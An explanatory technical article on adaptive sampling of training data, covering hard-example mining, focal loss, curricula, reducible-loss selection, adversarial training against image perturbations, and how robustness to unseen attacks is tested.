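# Adaptive sampling of training inputs as a defence: hard-example mining, performance-based curricula and robustness to unseen attacks

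## What does it mean to pick training inputs by how the model performs?

Adaptive sampling methods choose a machine-learning model's next training inputs based on its performance so far. Ordinary training uses uniform sampling, the baseline for these methods, in which every available item is equally likely to be drawn. A photograph that an image classifier mastered early on therefore comes up as often as one it still gets wrong. An adaptive sampler shifts the probabilities as the model trains, usually towards items on which the model fails and sometimes towards items it is just ready to learn. Researchers are interested in these methods in large part because they could save computing time, but also because they might make models more robust, meaning that they keep working when inputs come from a new source or have been altered on purpose to cause a mistake.

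### The sampling loop

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its errors become small. A loss function puts a number on each error: close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability, large when it is confidently wrong. With n training items, ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the plain average

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

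where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on item i. This average stands in for something nobody can compute, the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs that the model will meet. Even the finite average is too expensive to recompute for every small adjustment, so stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, works on a small random batch at a time. It computes the gradient of the batch's loss, which is the direction of steepest increase, and takes a short step the other way. Under uniform sampling the batch gradient is right on average and off by some noise on any given step.

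In adaptive sampling, the program repeatedly measures the model on candidate items, converts the measurements into sampling probabilities, draws a batch and trains on it. The algorithm in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) is typical. During the first epoch, or pass through the data, it samples uniformly and stores an importance score for every item. After that, it divides the scores by their sum before each batch to get probabilities, and keeps updating the scores as training goes on.

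Developers of language models use the loop too. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers each prompt in a batch several times. The program discards prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, ranks the rest by pass rate, and refills the batch by repeating the ones the model gets right most often.

Stored scores are out of date within a few thousand steps because the model has changed. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) also describes a cold-start problem, in which the losses of a nearly random model are a poor guide to which items are difficult, and adds that the passes over the data needed to refresh the scores can use up the time saved. A common solution is to draw a large pool of candidates uniformly, score only those, and train on a selection.

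Scoring candidates still takes compute. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, note that computing a loss takes at most a third of the work of a full training step on the same item, so scoring a pool of N candidates to train on b of them takes up to N/(3b) training steps' worth of compute. With a pool ten times the size of the batch, scoring can take over three times as much compute as training. Their method needed 18 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling on Clothing-1M, a set of about a million web-scraped pictures of clothes, but that figure leaves out the scoring. Extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, compared methods over equal clock time and found a more modest gain over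 uniform sampling, with test errors 5% to 17% lower in relative terms.

### Sampling, correcting and reweighting

Suppose the sampler draws item i, whose loss is ℓᵢ, with probability qᵢ. With the probabilities held at their current values, the average training step reduces Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ. Uniform sampling would reduce (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ, so adaptive sampling changes the training objective.

Take four items with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, and sample them in proportion to loss.

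| Item | Loss | Probability q | q × loss | Correction 1/(n × q) | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

The plain average is 0.5. The fourth column adds up to 1.31, and nearly all of it comes from item D. This total equals the sum of the squared losses divided by the sum of the losses. The average step points in the direction that reduces the sum of squares, so under the new objective one loss of 1.6 counts for far more than sixteen losses of 0.1.

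The last two columns correct for this. Whenever the program draws item i, it divides the loss by n × qᵢ, so that frequently drawn items count for less per draw and the expected value returns to 0.5. Katharopoulos and Fleuret write the same factor as 1/(N pᵢ), and *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) writes it as the uniform probability divided by the actual one. The corrected procedure is usually called importance sampling, and it changes only the noise. In the example the noise disappears, because every corrected draw gives exactly 0.5, while uncorrected uniform draws range from 0.1 to 1.6.

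Real training is harder because the program has to estimate a gradient rather than a loss. The noise in that estimate is smallest when each item's sampling probability is proportional to the length of its gradient. Calculating those lengths takes too much computation to be practical, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret found loss a rather poor substitute. They use an upper bound on the gradient's length that is faster to compute, and their program returns to uniform sampling whenever the expected reduction in noise is too small to justify the time spent on scoring.

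The difference between the two procedures is fundamental for robustness. A corrected sampler is designed to reach the same average as uniform sampling, but sooner. The full correction cancels the emphasis on hard cases, so a sampler meant to improve robustness through that emphasis must omit the correction or apply only part of it.

Reweighting the losses produces the same changed objective. The program draws inputs uniformly and multiplies each loss by n × qᵢ (here 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2), so the expected loss is again 1.31. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, describe both methods with one formula, in which an item's expected contribution to training is proportional to its sampling probability times its loss weight.

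Resampling and reweighting are equal on average, but large weights on rarely drawn examples can make training unstable. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, built a toy problem with two groups. The second group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so reweighting has to multiply its losses by 6. At their learning rate of 0.5, a single draw from that group moves the parameter past the best solution and leaves it twice as far away on the other side. The squared distance from the best solution grows by an average of 30% per step, and the run can end up in the wrong minimum. If the program instead draws the second group 60% of the time and uses no weights, the squared distance shrinks by an average of 45% per step. The example is artificial and a smaller learning rate would reduce the effect,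 but An and colleagues saw the same pattern in classification and regression experiments.

### Design choices

The unit of sampling can be anything the program can draw repeatedly, such as a single example, a group (for example, all the scans from one hospital) or an environment (for example, a level of a game in which an agent learns to act). In training against attacks, the sampler can choose among types of attack or among strengths of one type. With larger units, each score is based on more measurements, but the sampler can target specific inputs less precisely.

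Methods also differ in the signal they use to measure performance. Loss is the most common because training already computes it. Error rate is coarser but easier to interpret, and suits tasks whose answers can be checked. Distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's answer, so it separates inputs the model gets right by a wide margin from those it gets right only narrowly. Learning progress is the recent change in any of these measures.

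An item's progress can matter as well as its current loss. In *Beyond Sample Hardness*, Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed images with similar smoothed losses at epoch 60 and found that some went on to improve while others fluctuated or got worse. Their sampler therefore scores each item on its smoothed loss and on how much that loss has recently fallen and risen. A small network learns how to weigh the three, and its reward is the drop in loss over the full training set. Calculating that reward requires computing the loss on every item in every round. By the one-third rule above, training on half the data this way therefore takes closer to five sixths of a normal epoch's compute than half.

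All these signals are called "difficulty", but *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds no accepted rigorous definition of the term and counts five families of measures in conventional deep learning alone (loss, gradients, uncertainty, repeated training runs and distances). *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) draws attention to whose difficulty is being measured. In the theory of curriculum learning, an item is hard if a fully trained model would find it hard, while in hard-example mining it is hard if the current model does. Only the second kind of score changes as the model learns. Toborek and colleagues sorted 107 strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found notions of difficulty so different that results labelled "curriculum" often could not be compared.

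The remaining choice is whether to start with hard or easy inputs. Hard-example mining selects inputs with high losses or wrong answers from the start, as *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) did for object detection. A classical curriculum starts with easy inputs. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a general scheme in which a difficulty measurer ranks the inputs and a scheduler adds harder ones over time, usually until training samples uniformly from the full set. Such a curriculum counts as adaptive only if the model's measured performance changes the schedule or the ranking, which rules out a curriculum fixed in advance by sentence length.

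The middle of the range, between the two, is particularly appealing in reinforcement learning for language models. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model answers the same problem several times and learns from the differences in reward between its answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, it has nothing to learn from. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, to test whether staying in the middle is best. They re-estimated difficulty as the model changed. A sampler that always chose medium problems reached 64.5% test accuracy. One that moved on to somewhat harder problems reached 65.9%, but accuracy fell to 64.1% after a further move. These are averages of three runs and the gaps are small, but the rise and fall suggest that the level of difficulty needs tuning.

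### Adversarial training

Everything so far picks from items that already exist. Adversarial training makes new ones. It starts from the discovery that tiny, deliberate changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a good classifier give a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

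min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ a change to the input, S the set of changes the attacker may make, and E the average over the data. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked inputs.

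Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random allowed change. It then repeatedly computes how the loss depends on each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into S if it falls outside. The program then trains the model on the altered image with its correct label. Because this training changes the model, the search starts again for the next batch.

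Adversarial training is closely related to adaptive sampling. If S were a short list of changes, the inner maximum would equal the loss from a sampler that always picks the worst change on the list. Plain adversarial training still draws the underlying images uniformly and keeps S fixed, so an adaptive sampler could still choose which images to attack, with what type of attack, and how hard.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have remained effective, and notes that training against stronger attacks produces more resistant models. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat and adds the computing time needed to search for attacks.

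The set S is the core of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a full threat model also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. In a typical one, the attacker knows the network completely, can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε (an L∞ limit), and aims to cause any wrong answer. They argue that without a threat model, no experiment could properly refute a claim of robustness.

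Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack makes the model fail. The two need not add up to 100%, because their denominators can differ. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 46 of those 90 stay correct under attack, robust accuracy is 46%. If the attacker tries only the 90 images that the model had right, the attack success rate is 44 out of 90, or 49%. The choice of denominator varies, so it needs checking.

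### The ladder of tests

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. A weak attack misses bad inputs that a better one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed change. Tests therefore form a series, each removing something that the training could have relied on. The examples below are for an image classifier trained against ten-step PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

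| Test | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack | Only the images | Ten-step PGD, limit of 8 levels |
| Stronger run | Search effort | A thousand steps from many random starts, same limit |
| Different search method | How the attacker looks for bad inputs | A search that uses the model's answers and no gradients, same limit |
| New threat model | Which changes the attacker may make | Warping the image, or adding artificial fog |
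| Natural distribution shift | Where the data come from, with no attacker | Photographs from another camera or country |

The second and third rungs catch defences that only make bad inputs harder to find. Gradient masking, for example, makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the bad inputs in place, so an attacker who works from the model's outputs can still find them. This is why Carlini and colleagues consider existing attacks on default settings inadequate and insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. NIST cites one study that used adaptive attacks to get round 13 published defences.

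There is reasonable evidence that PGD training protects against other gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients.

A new threat model differs from a new attack within the same threat model. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate the attack space, the set of permitted changes, from the attack procedure that searches it, and define a space by its type and strength. A stronger run or a new search method changes only the procedure. Raising the limit from 8 levels to 16 changes the space but keeps the type. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) would already count that as an unforeseen adversary, because the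 attacker's set strictly contains the one used in training. The stricter definition of an unseen attack requires a type that the developers used neither to train nor to tune the defence. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built fog, snow and other attacks for use only at test time, and found that the defences of the day gave little protection. Such a failure does not break a defence that was claimed to resist only attacks within its own threat model.

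Natural distribution shift comes last in this sequence, but it is not the hardest case. Kang and colleagues liken an unseen attack to a mismatch between training and test data. The two are similar, but an attacker searches for the worst case, while natural shift, such as a change of camera, involves no such search, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why hard inputs might help, or hurt

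The argument for favouring hard inputs is that a model learns almost nothing from revisiting items it has already learnt, because their loss is near zero and their gradients are tiny. Katharopoulos and Fleuret observe that after a few epochs most items could be dropped from training without affecting the final model. Favouring hard inputs is also attractive for defence, because an attacker will look for inputs the model gets wrong.

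The rival intuition is that many inputs are hard because the data is flawed. If item D in the four-item example is a cat labelled "dog", 80% of the sampler's draws train the model on an error. In controlled experiments, Mindermann and colleagues found that the points with the highest loss or gradient were overwhelmingly those whose labels they had corrupted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, likewise found that methods which favour high losses degrade on noisy and corrupted data. Concentrating on hard inputs also means that the model trains on the others less often and can forget what it learned from them. In a batch of ten draws from the example, there is a 35% chance that neither A nor B appears.

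Mindermann and colleagues try to keep the benefit without the noise by ranking items on reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus the loss of a second model trained only on separate, held-out data. Both models have a high loss on a mislabelled cat, so the difference is small and the sampler skips it. The sampler also skips outliers, inputs unlike most of the data, on the grounds that they rarely appear at test time. This is a sensible way to speed up training when the test data resemble the training data, but a defence is meant for cases where they don't. Some of the discarded outliers may be the training examples closest to the inputs that a new source or an attacker will supply.

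## How do hard-example mining and easy-first curricula work, and when do they beat uniform sampling?

The benefit of adaptive sampling on ordinary test data (new inputs from the same source as the training data) depends mostly on what the training set contains. Hard-example mining has had its clearest successes in object detection, where easy items can outnumber useful ones by thousands to one. Easy-first curricula help when many labels are wrong or training has to be short. When none of these conditions holds, large controlled tests have found little or no gain over uniform sampling.

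### Bootstrapping

Hard-example mining began as a way to handle a training set that was too big to use in full. A face detector of the 1990s slid a small window across a picture and classified each position as a face or not a face. Pictures of faces were scarce, but the supply of non-faces was practically endless because almost every window in every picture was one.

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* credits Sung and Poggio with introducing bootstrapping in the mid-1990s. They trained a detector on their face images and a small set of non-faces, then ran it on random pictures. Whenever it mistook part of a picture for a face, they added that part to the training set as a non-face. They then retrained the detector and repeated the process. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same method for a neural network,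 so they didn't have to hand-pick a set of non-faces that covered everything that isn't a face.

Bootstrapping later became standard in object detection under the name hard negative mining. It was especially common with support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers that preceded deep networks. For SVMs, a form of the procedure provably reaches the same solution as training on the full dataset. The version for other models usually runs for only one round and has no such guarantee.

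The procedure alternates between two long phases. The program searches for the mistakes of a fixed model, then trains the model on a fixed set of examples. This suits an SVM, which trains quickly, but a deep network needs hundreds of thousands of small training steps, and stopping to scan many images between them would take far too long. For this reason, the best detectors did not use mining for a while.

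### Online hard-example mining

Online hard-example mining (OHEM) brought it back in 2016 by shortening both phases to a single training step. It was designed for Fast R-CNN, a detector that receives an image with around 2,000 candidate regions and assigns each region to an object class or to the background. Each step works as follows:

1. One part of the network processes two whole images and produces a map of visual features that all their regions share.
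2. A read-only copy of the rest of the network computes the loss on every region, about 4,000 in total.
3. The program sorts the regions by loss. Where two regions overlap heavily, it drops the one with the lower loss, so that it doesn't count the same mistake several times.
4. It keeps the 64 worst regions from each image and trains on those 128 alone.

The second step is practical in detection because the regions share the computation's demanding first part. In ordinary image classification, every candidate is a separate image and needs its own full pass through the network.

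Fast R-CNN's original sampler was also non-uniform. It drew 128 regions at random, but a quarter had to be objects, and background regions had to overlap an object slightly because these were expected to be confusing. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* compares this sampler with hard-example mining on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Scores are given as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. COCO's version requires more accurately positioned boxes.

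| Test set | Original sampler | OHEM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| VOC 2007, extra training data | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| VOC 2012, extra training data | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

The first row is the most reliable because the researchers reran the original detector on their own training schedule. The other baselines are previously published scores for that detector.

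OHEM's advantage could come from choosing hard regions or from looking at more regions. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained the original detector on batches of 2,048 regions with no selection, after retuning the learning rate (the size of each training step). This detector scored 68.7 on VOC 2007, so roughly half of OHEM's 2.7-point gain came from using more regions and the rest from selection. This is the closest of the comparisons to a test of adaptive against uniform sampling. OHEM scored higher and also trained faster, because it computed gradients for far fewer regions.

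OHEM was slower than the original sampler. Each step took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57 on the larger of two networks, and 0.22 instead of 0.13 on the smaller. Both methods ran for 80,000 steps, which works out to about 22 hours for OHEM and 13 for the original sampler on the larger network. Longer training with the original sampler might therefore have produced some of the same gain.

OHEM ended with the lowest average loss over all regions in the training set, including the easy ones it rarely trained on, even though its uncorrected sampling changes the training objective. Easy background probably stays easy without much training, and if the model started to forget a class, the losses on that class would rise until the sampler selected it again.

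### Class imbalance and focal loss

Much of OHEM's success comes from the imbalance between background and object examples. A detector that scans every position in an image may process 100,000 background examples for each object, and even one that starts from candidate regions may process 70. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied detectors that classify about 100,000 locations per image in a single pass. These were faster but less accurate than designs that first filter out most of the background. They attributed the accuracy gap to the large number of easy locations.

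Let pₜ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The usual loss is −log(pₜ), which is small but not zero for an easy location. Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background locations with pₜ = 0.99 and 100 hard locations with pₜ = 0.1. Each easy location has a loss of about 0.01, but these losses add up to about 1,005, while those of the hard locations add up to about 230. More than 80% of the total loss comes from locations that the model already classifies almost perfectly.

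Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

FL(pₜ) = −(1 − pₜ)^γ log(pₜ)

With γ = 0 this is the usual loss, and a larger γ puts more emphasis on hard locations. With γ = 2, the easy locations in the example contribute 0.1 in total and the hard ones 187. This setting divides the loss by 100 at a location where pₜ = 0.9, but by at most four at a location the model gets wrong.

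Focal loss is a smooth version of hard-example mining that reweights examples according to the current model's predictions. The detector still trains on every location, with no cut-off between hard and easy ones. Focal loss needs no extra scoring pass because the detector already computes all the losses.

In Lin and colleagues' tests on COCO, the best fixed weighting of objects against background scored 31.1, and focal loss raised this to 34.0. On a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while OHEM scored between 24.0 and 32.8 across nine combinations of settings. Discarding the easy locations was therefore worse than keeping them at low weight, at least for this kind of detector. Raising γ from 2 to 5, which puts more emphasis on hard locations, lowered the smaller network's score from 34.0 to 32.2. A different formula with a similarly shaped curve did about as well as focal loss.

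In statistics, a robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. Using either hard-example mining or focal loss means assuming that a large error is worth learning from, which is reasonable for hand-labelled photographs but much less so for labels scraped from the web.

### Curriculum learning

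Curricula start from the other end. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea its standard formulation. Let P(z) be the target distribution, the one from which the model should ultimately learn, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At stage λ, the program draws example z from

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

where the weight W_λ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the entropy of Q_λ, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, keeps rising. All the weights reach 1 at the end, so training finishes on the target distribution. The simplest case has two stages, with easy examples first and then the full set.

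Their explanation for why this might work comes from continuation methods in optimisation. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, where every small step increases the loss even though better solutions exist elsewhere. A continuation method first minimises a smoothed version of the loss, then gradually removes the smoothing while following the minimum. Training on easy examples first would act like minimising the smoothed version and lead the model towards a better region.

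To test this, Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to classify 32-by-32-pixel images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less, and later switched to the general shapes. Over 20 random starts, the network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 epochs on the easy shapes. Because the curriculum network had seen more distinct images than the baseline, they also trained a network on both sets mixed from the start. This network did significantly worse than the curriculum network, and about as well as one that switched to the general shapes after 16 epochs.

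Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained a linear SVM on 50 points from two overlapping clusters, and it misclassified 17.1% of new points. When they kept only the training points on the correct side of the ideal boundary, the error fell to 16.3%. Here "easy" means "not noisy", and the gain came from leaving out misleading points rather than from ordering them.

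### Self-paced learning

Bengio and colleagues knew in advance which shapes were easy. For most datasets nobody does, and what a person finds easy may not be easy for the model. Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the model's own loss decide. In each round, their method chooses the parameters w together with a switch vᵢ for every item, which is 1 if the item takes part in training and 0 if not, by minimising

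r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σ vᵢ

Here fᵢ(w) is the loss on item i, and r(w) is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters from becoming extreme. Including an item adds its loss to the total and subtracts a fixed 1/K, so for given parameters the total is lowest when the program includes only the items whose loss is below 1/K. The program alternates between setting the switches and refitting the parameters, then lowers K, which raises the threshold. Kumar and colleagues chose the first threshold so that more than half of the items fell below it, and multiplied it by 1.3 in each round until every item was included.

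The four items from the previous section have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, so a threshold of 0.25 lets in only the first three. If the last item's loss stayed at 1.6, it would not enter training for another eight rounds. If that item is mislabelled, the delay lets the model learn from the other three first. The item still gets in eventually unless training stops early.

Kumar and colleagues worked with models that have to infer something the labels leave out, such as where the car is in a photograph. The standard training algorithm for these models easily gets stuck in poor local minima. On one task, grouping nouns that refer to the same thing, self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective in 11 of 40 experiments and a significantly worse one in only one. It also took slightly less time.

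Their results on DNA sequences are more mixed. The task was to predict which sequences bind to a given protein. For three of the five proteins, the test errors of self-paced learning and the standard algorithm differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of the average gain came from one protein, for which self-paced learning cut the error from 35.4% to 30.8% because the standard algorithm had got stuck. Self-paced learning also took 56% longer to train on average, and the standard algorithm could have used that time for more random starts.

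### A controlled test of ordering

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to separate the effect of order from a curriculum's other effects. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably models that had not been trained on it classified it correctly. A pacing function set how many images were available at each point in training, for example the easiest 20% at first and all of them by four fifths of the way through. They drew each batch uniformly from the available images.

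The experiments combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The random order is the control, because the training set still grows over time but difficulty plays no part. Each of the 540 combinations ran three times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Every run took 35,200 steps, equivalent to 100 epochs of ordinary training.

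Many of the combinations beat the average ordinary run. But even if the 180 results differed only by luck, the best would land about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, assuming they follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore also did 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. No pacing function or order beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. The order made no visible difference, and on CIFAR-10 the best average accuracy came from a random order.

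One reason may be that uniform sampling already produces an implicit curriculum. Wu and colleagues recorded when each image was learnt across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, and found that similar networks learn images in much the same order under uniform sampling. Showing the easy images first barely changed this order. Only the hard-first curriculum changed it substantially, and it brought no benefit.

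Curricula still had no advantage when training was cut to 17,600 steps, but easy-first training beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (about five epochs), and by a larger margin at 352 steps (about one epoch). Hard-first training didn't help. In the shortest runs even the random order beat the baseline, so part of the benefit came from repeating a small set of images rather than from the images being easy.

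For the same number of steps, the curricula used more compute than uniform sampling, because their difficulty scores came from other models that Wu and colleagues had already trained. Someone with only enough compute for one epoch is unlikely to be able to train several scoring models first, so the curricula help mainly when scores are already available or take very little compute to produce. The scores also stayed fixed during training, so these curricula were not adaptive in the sense of the previous section.

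Wu and colleagues also scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and easy-first training did best by a large margin at every level because it could filter out the noisy images. With 20% and with 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules in effect ignored those images throughout training. At 40% noise, such a filter would have had to keep 60% of the images, and none of the tested schedules did that.

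Experiments on larger food photographs showed the same pattern. Curricula didn't help when networks trained fully on clean labels, but they did help when training lasted only five epochs or used noisy web labels. Similarly, *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) shows mathematically that, in one setting, a simple network that sees easy examples first learns faster but ends up only modestly better.

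### Reducible-loss selection

The previous section introduced reducible loss as a way to avoid mislabelled items. Mindermann and colleagues derived this score by asking which candidate, if the model trained on it, would most reduce the loss on a held-out dataset.

Trying out every candidate would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule turns the question round. How much candidate (x, y) would help to predict the held-out labels is the same as how much the held-out data would help to predict y:

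log p(y_ho | x_ho; D_t ∪ (x, y)) = log p(y | x; D_t ∪ D_ho) − log p(y | x; D_t) + constant

D_t is the data the model has trained on so far, D_ho is the held-out set with inputs x_ho and labels y_ho, and the constant is the same for every candidate. The right-hand side needs no trial training on individual candidates, only a model that has also learnt from the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues replace that with a second model trained on the held-out data alone, so that its losses need computing only once. The score for each candidate is then

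reducible loss = L[y | x; D_t] − L[y | x; D_ho]

where L is the usual loss, −log p. The program trains on the candidates with the highest scores. Some invented numbers show how this differs from choosing by loss alone.

| Candidate | Current loss | Second model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, already learnt | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Cat in an unusual pose, not yet learnt | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
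| Cat labelled "dog" | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Outlier, such as a cat drawn in chalk | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

A sampler that goes by current loss would pick the mislabelled cat first and the chalk drawing second. Reducible loss picks the unusual pose.

The second model can be surprisingly inaccurate. For Clothing-1M, a set of web-scraped clothing pictures, it trained on 10% of the data for 37 times fewer steps than the main models and reached only 62% accuracy. One such model was enough for 40 training runs across five architectures. The main models reached a final accuracy 2% higher than under uniform sampling and needed 18 times fewer steps. Including the compute used for scoring, with a pool ten times the size of the batch, the total saving in compute is roughly fourfold. That would still be a large gain, but Clothing-1M is the main benchmark for noisy labels, which favours this method.

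### Batch selection at equal compute

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested reducible-loss selection and a loss-based method called selective backprop on language models. Selective backprop computes each candidate's loss, finds its percentile among recent losses, and keeps the candidate with a probability equal to that percentile raised to a power β. With β = 1, a candidate at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance of being kept and one at the 10th percentile has a 10% chance. The method does not correct for this uneven sampling, so by design it shifts training towards high-loss examples.

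Kaddour and colleagues mainly wanted to make the comparison fair. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it gradually, and models tend to perform best only once it has reached its minimum. Suppose that two methods each have a schedule of 100,000 steps, and the new one finishes in 10 hours while the baseline takes 20. After 10 hours, the baseline is only halfway through its schedule and looks worse than it would if its schedule had been set to end then. The team found this flaw in several earlier papers, including the one that introduced selective backprop. In their own tests, they gave each method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine and set the learning rate to reach its minimum exactly when the budget ran out.

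Kaddour and colleagues first trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT to fill in missing words, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The table shows averages from models trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

| Method | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 12 hours | GLUE, 24 hours | Validation loss, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 2.10 |
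| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 2.18 |
| Reducible loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 2.16 |

Uniform sampling has the best figure in every column. The GLUE gaps at 24 hours mean little because they are smaller than the baseline's own variation between runs, but the gaps in validation loss (the loss on held-out text, where lower is better) are much larger than the noise. The comparison also favoured reducible-loss selection, because it didn't count the compute used by the second model. Uniform sampling was also competitive on two other text collections, one of books and Wikipedia and the other a varied mix that included code and mathematics.

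Scoring overhead explains only part of this. Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour test without counting the time spent on selection, so that every method trained for the same number of steps. Selective backprop then took about 1.7 times as long as uniform sampling, and reducible-loss selection took 5.3 times as long. Even so, uniform sampling reached a validation loss of 2.21 and a GLUE score of 77.8, compared with 2.23 and 77.9 for selective backprop and 2.19 and 77.2 for reducible-loss selection. This suggests that using extra machines for scoring would not have given either method a clear advantage over uniform sampling.

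The type of data probably explains much of the contrast with Clothing-1M. The models trained on C4 for less than one epoch, so they never returned to a passage they had already learnt, and skipping such repeats is a large part of the benefit of selection. Filling in missing words also needs no human labels that could be wrong, although web text has many other flaws. The models were small and trained on a single graphics card, so the result doesn't rule out gains at larger scale.

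### Ordering text for language models

More recently, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested the order of training text for language models, comparing five ordering strategies and six measures of difficulty with random order. Some combinations consistently beat random order, particularly in the early and middle phases of training, and using a curriculum as a warm-up before random order could improve results further. The early lead fits what Wu and colleagues saw in short training runs, but Kaddour and colleagues warn that a lead halfway through training may be gone by the end.

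*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models of several sizes on text in random order and under three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. All the runs used a fixed set of text sequences, so the curricula changed when a model saw a passage and added no scoring during training. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases in every order. In the smaller models, random order produced noisier gradients and more signs of instability late in training, but these differences were smaller in larger models.

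The training text came from The Pile, which combines many sources, some linguistically simpler than others. Sorting by difficulty therefore also changed which sources the models saw at each stage, and the experiment could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source.

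## Does training on the worst-served groups help on data from other sources?

Favouring the groups on which a model does worst helps when the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. When the test data come from a new source, such as a hospital that contributed no training images, this approach has usually done no better, and sometimes clearly worse, than plain training, which minimises the average loss under uniform sampling.

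Researchers call the first situation subpopulation shift and the second domain generalisation. *ProME* (2026) defines subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of the groups, while the inputs within each group keep the same distribution. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including examples of both. One dataset tests whether a filter for toxic comments works equally well on comments about different religions and ethnic groups, including those that few training comments mention. In another, a model learns to recognise tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from a different hospital, where the staining may look different.

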